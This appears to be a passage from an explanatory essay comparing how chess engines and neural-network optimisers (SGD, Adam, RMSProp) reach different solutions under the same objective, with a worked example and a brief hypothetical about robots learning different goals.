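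In a smaller test, *Evaluating Deep Learning-based Chess-Engine Endgame Strategies*, de Brito Neto, Silva Filho and colleagues had Leela and Stockfish play 19 textbook endgames, with 200 moves in total, at several search depths. Using each engine's best depth for each endgame, Leela matched 81 of the textbook moves and Stockfish matched 45. Other moves may also win, so the low figures don't mean that the engines played badly. An early departure from the book may also prevent later matches, because the engine then faces a different position. Matching a list of moves is therefore a poor measure of whether two players share a strategy.

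### Networks that match on the standard test

Outside chess, the same question arises about methods for training neural networks. These methods, which engineers call optimisers, adjust a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Two methods that use the same error measure and examples have the same objective, and the outcome of each is the trained network it produces.

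Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2024), in *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?*, compared image classifiers trained with three methods. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts weights by following the slope of the error. Adam and RMSProp do too, but they rescale each step so that weights with a small slope still move a noticeable distance. On seven sets of images, the three methods produced networks with similar accuracy on ordinary test images.

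The researchers then disturbed the images slightly, either with random noise or with changes chosen to cause mistakes. The networks trained with SGD were more accurate on every set, but by very different margins:

| Images | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 69% | 66% | 65% |
| Objects in 101 classes (Caltech101) | 71% | 55% | 53% |
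| Objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 56% | 45% | 48% |

Ma and his co-authors attribute this to information in the images that has little to do with the right label. They removed faint components or fine detail from the training images, and the networks still did well on the original test images. Networks must therefore learn to use the relevant information, but the objective does little to constrain how they respond to the rest. Noise in the coarsest patterns affected all three kinds of network about equally, but noise in finer patterns did not.

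Suppose, for example, that a program predicts a number by multiplying each of two inputs by a weight and adding the results. In every training example, the first input equals the right answer and the second is a tenth of it, so when the answer is 1, the inputs are 1 and 0.1. Any pair of weights fits these examples perfectly if the first weight plus a tenth of the second equals 1.

Both weights start at zero. Ordinary gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as fast as the second, because the slope for the first weight is ten times as steep, and ends at about (0.99, 0.10). Sign gradient descent, a simplified relative of Adam, moves both weights by the same amount at each step and ends at about (0.91, 0.91). Neither program makes errors on the training examples.

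Now suppose a disturbance raises the second input from 0.1 to 0.6, while the right answer is still 1. The first program predicts about 1.05 and the second about 1.45. In a similar model, Ma and his co-authors show that a perfect fit is more vulnerable to small disturbances when the sum of its squared weights is larger. In the example, this sum is 0.99 for the first program and 1.65 for the second.

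More training would not make the programs more alike. Once the error is zero, its slope is zero too, so neither method changes the weights further. The two programs are like the perfect optimisers that turned all the switches on or all of them off.

The two programs ended up with different weights because more than one pair was best under the original objective. Adding a tiny penalty for the sum of the squared weights would leave only one best pair, very close to the first program's. Both methods would then end up there if their steps became small enough.

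The networks in this study only label images, so they have no preferences over what happens in the world. Networks that act may have different preferences even if they share a training objective, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose two robots learn to collect water on floors where the fast tap is always red. One may come to value water and the other red taps, and both would do equally well in training. If somebody paints the slow tap red and the fast one blue, the robots will go to different taps. This would not count against the claim that optimisers with the same preferences behave alike over long horizons, because the robots' preferences differed all along.
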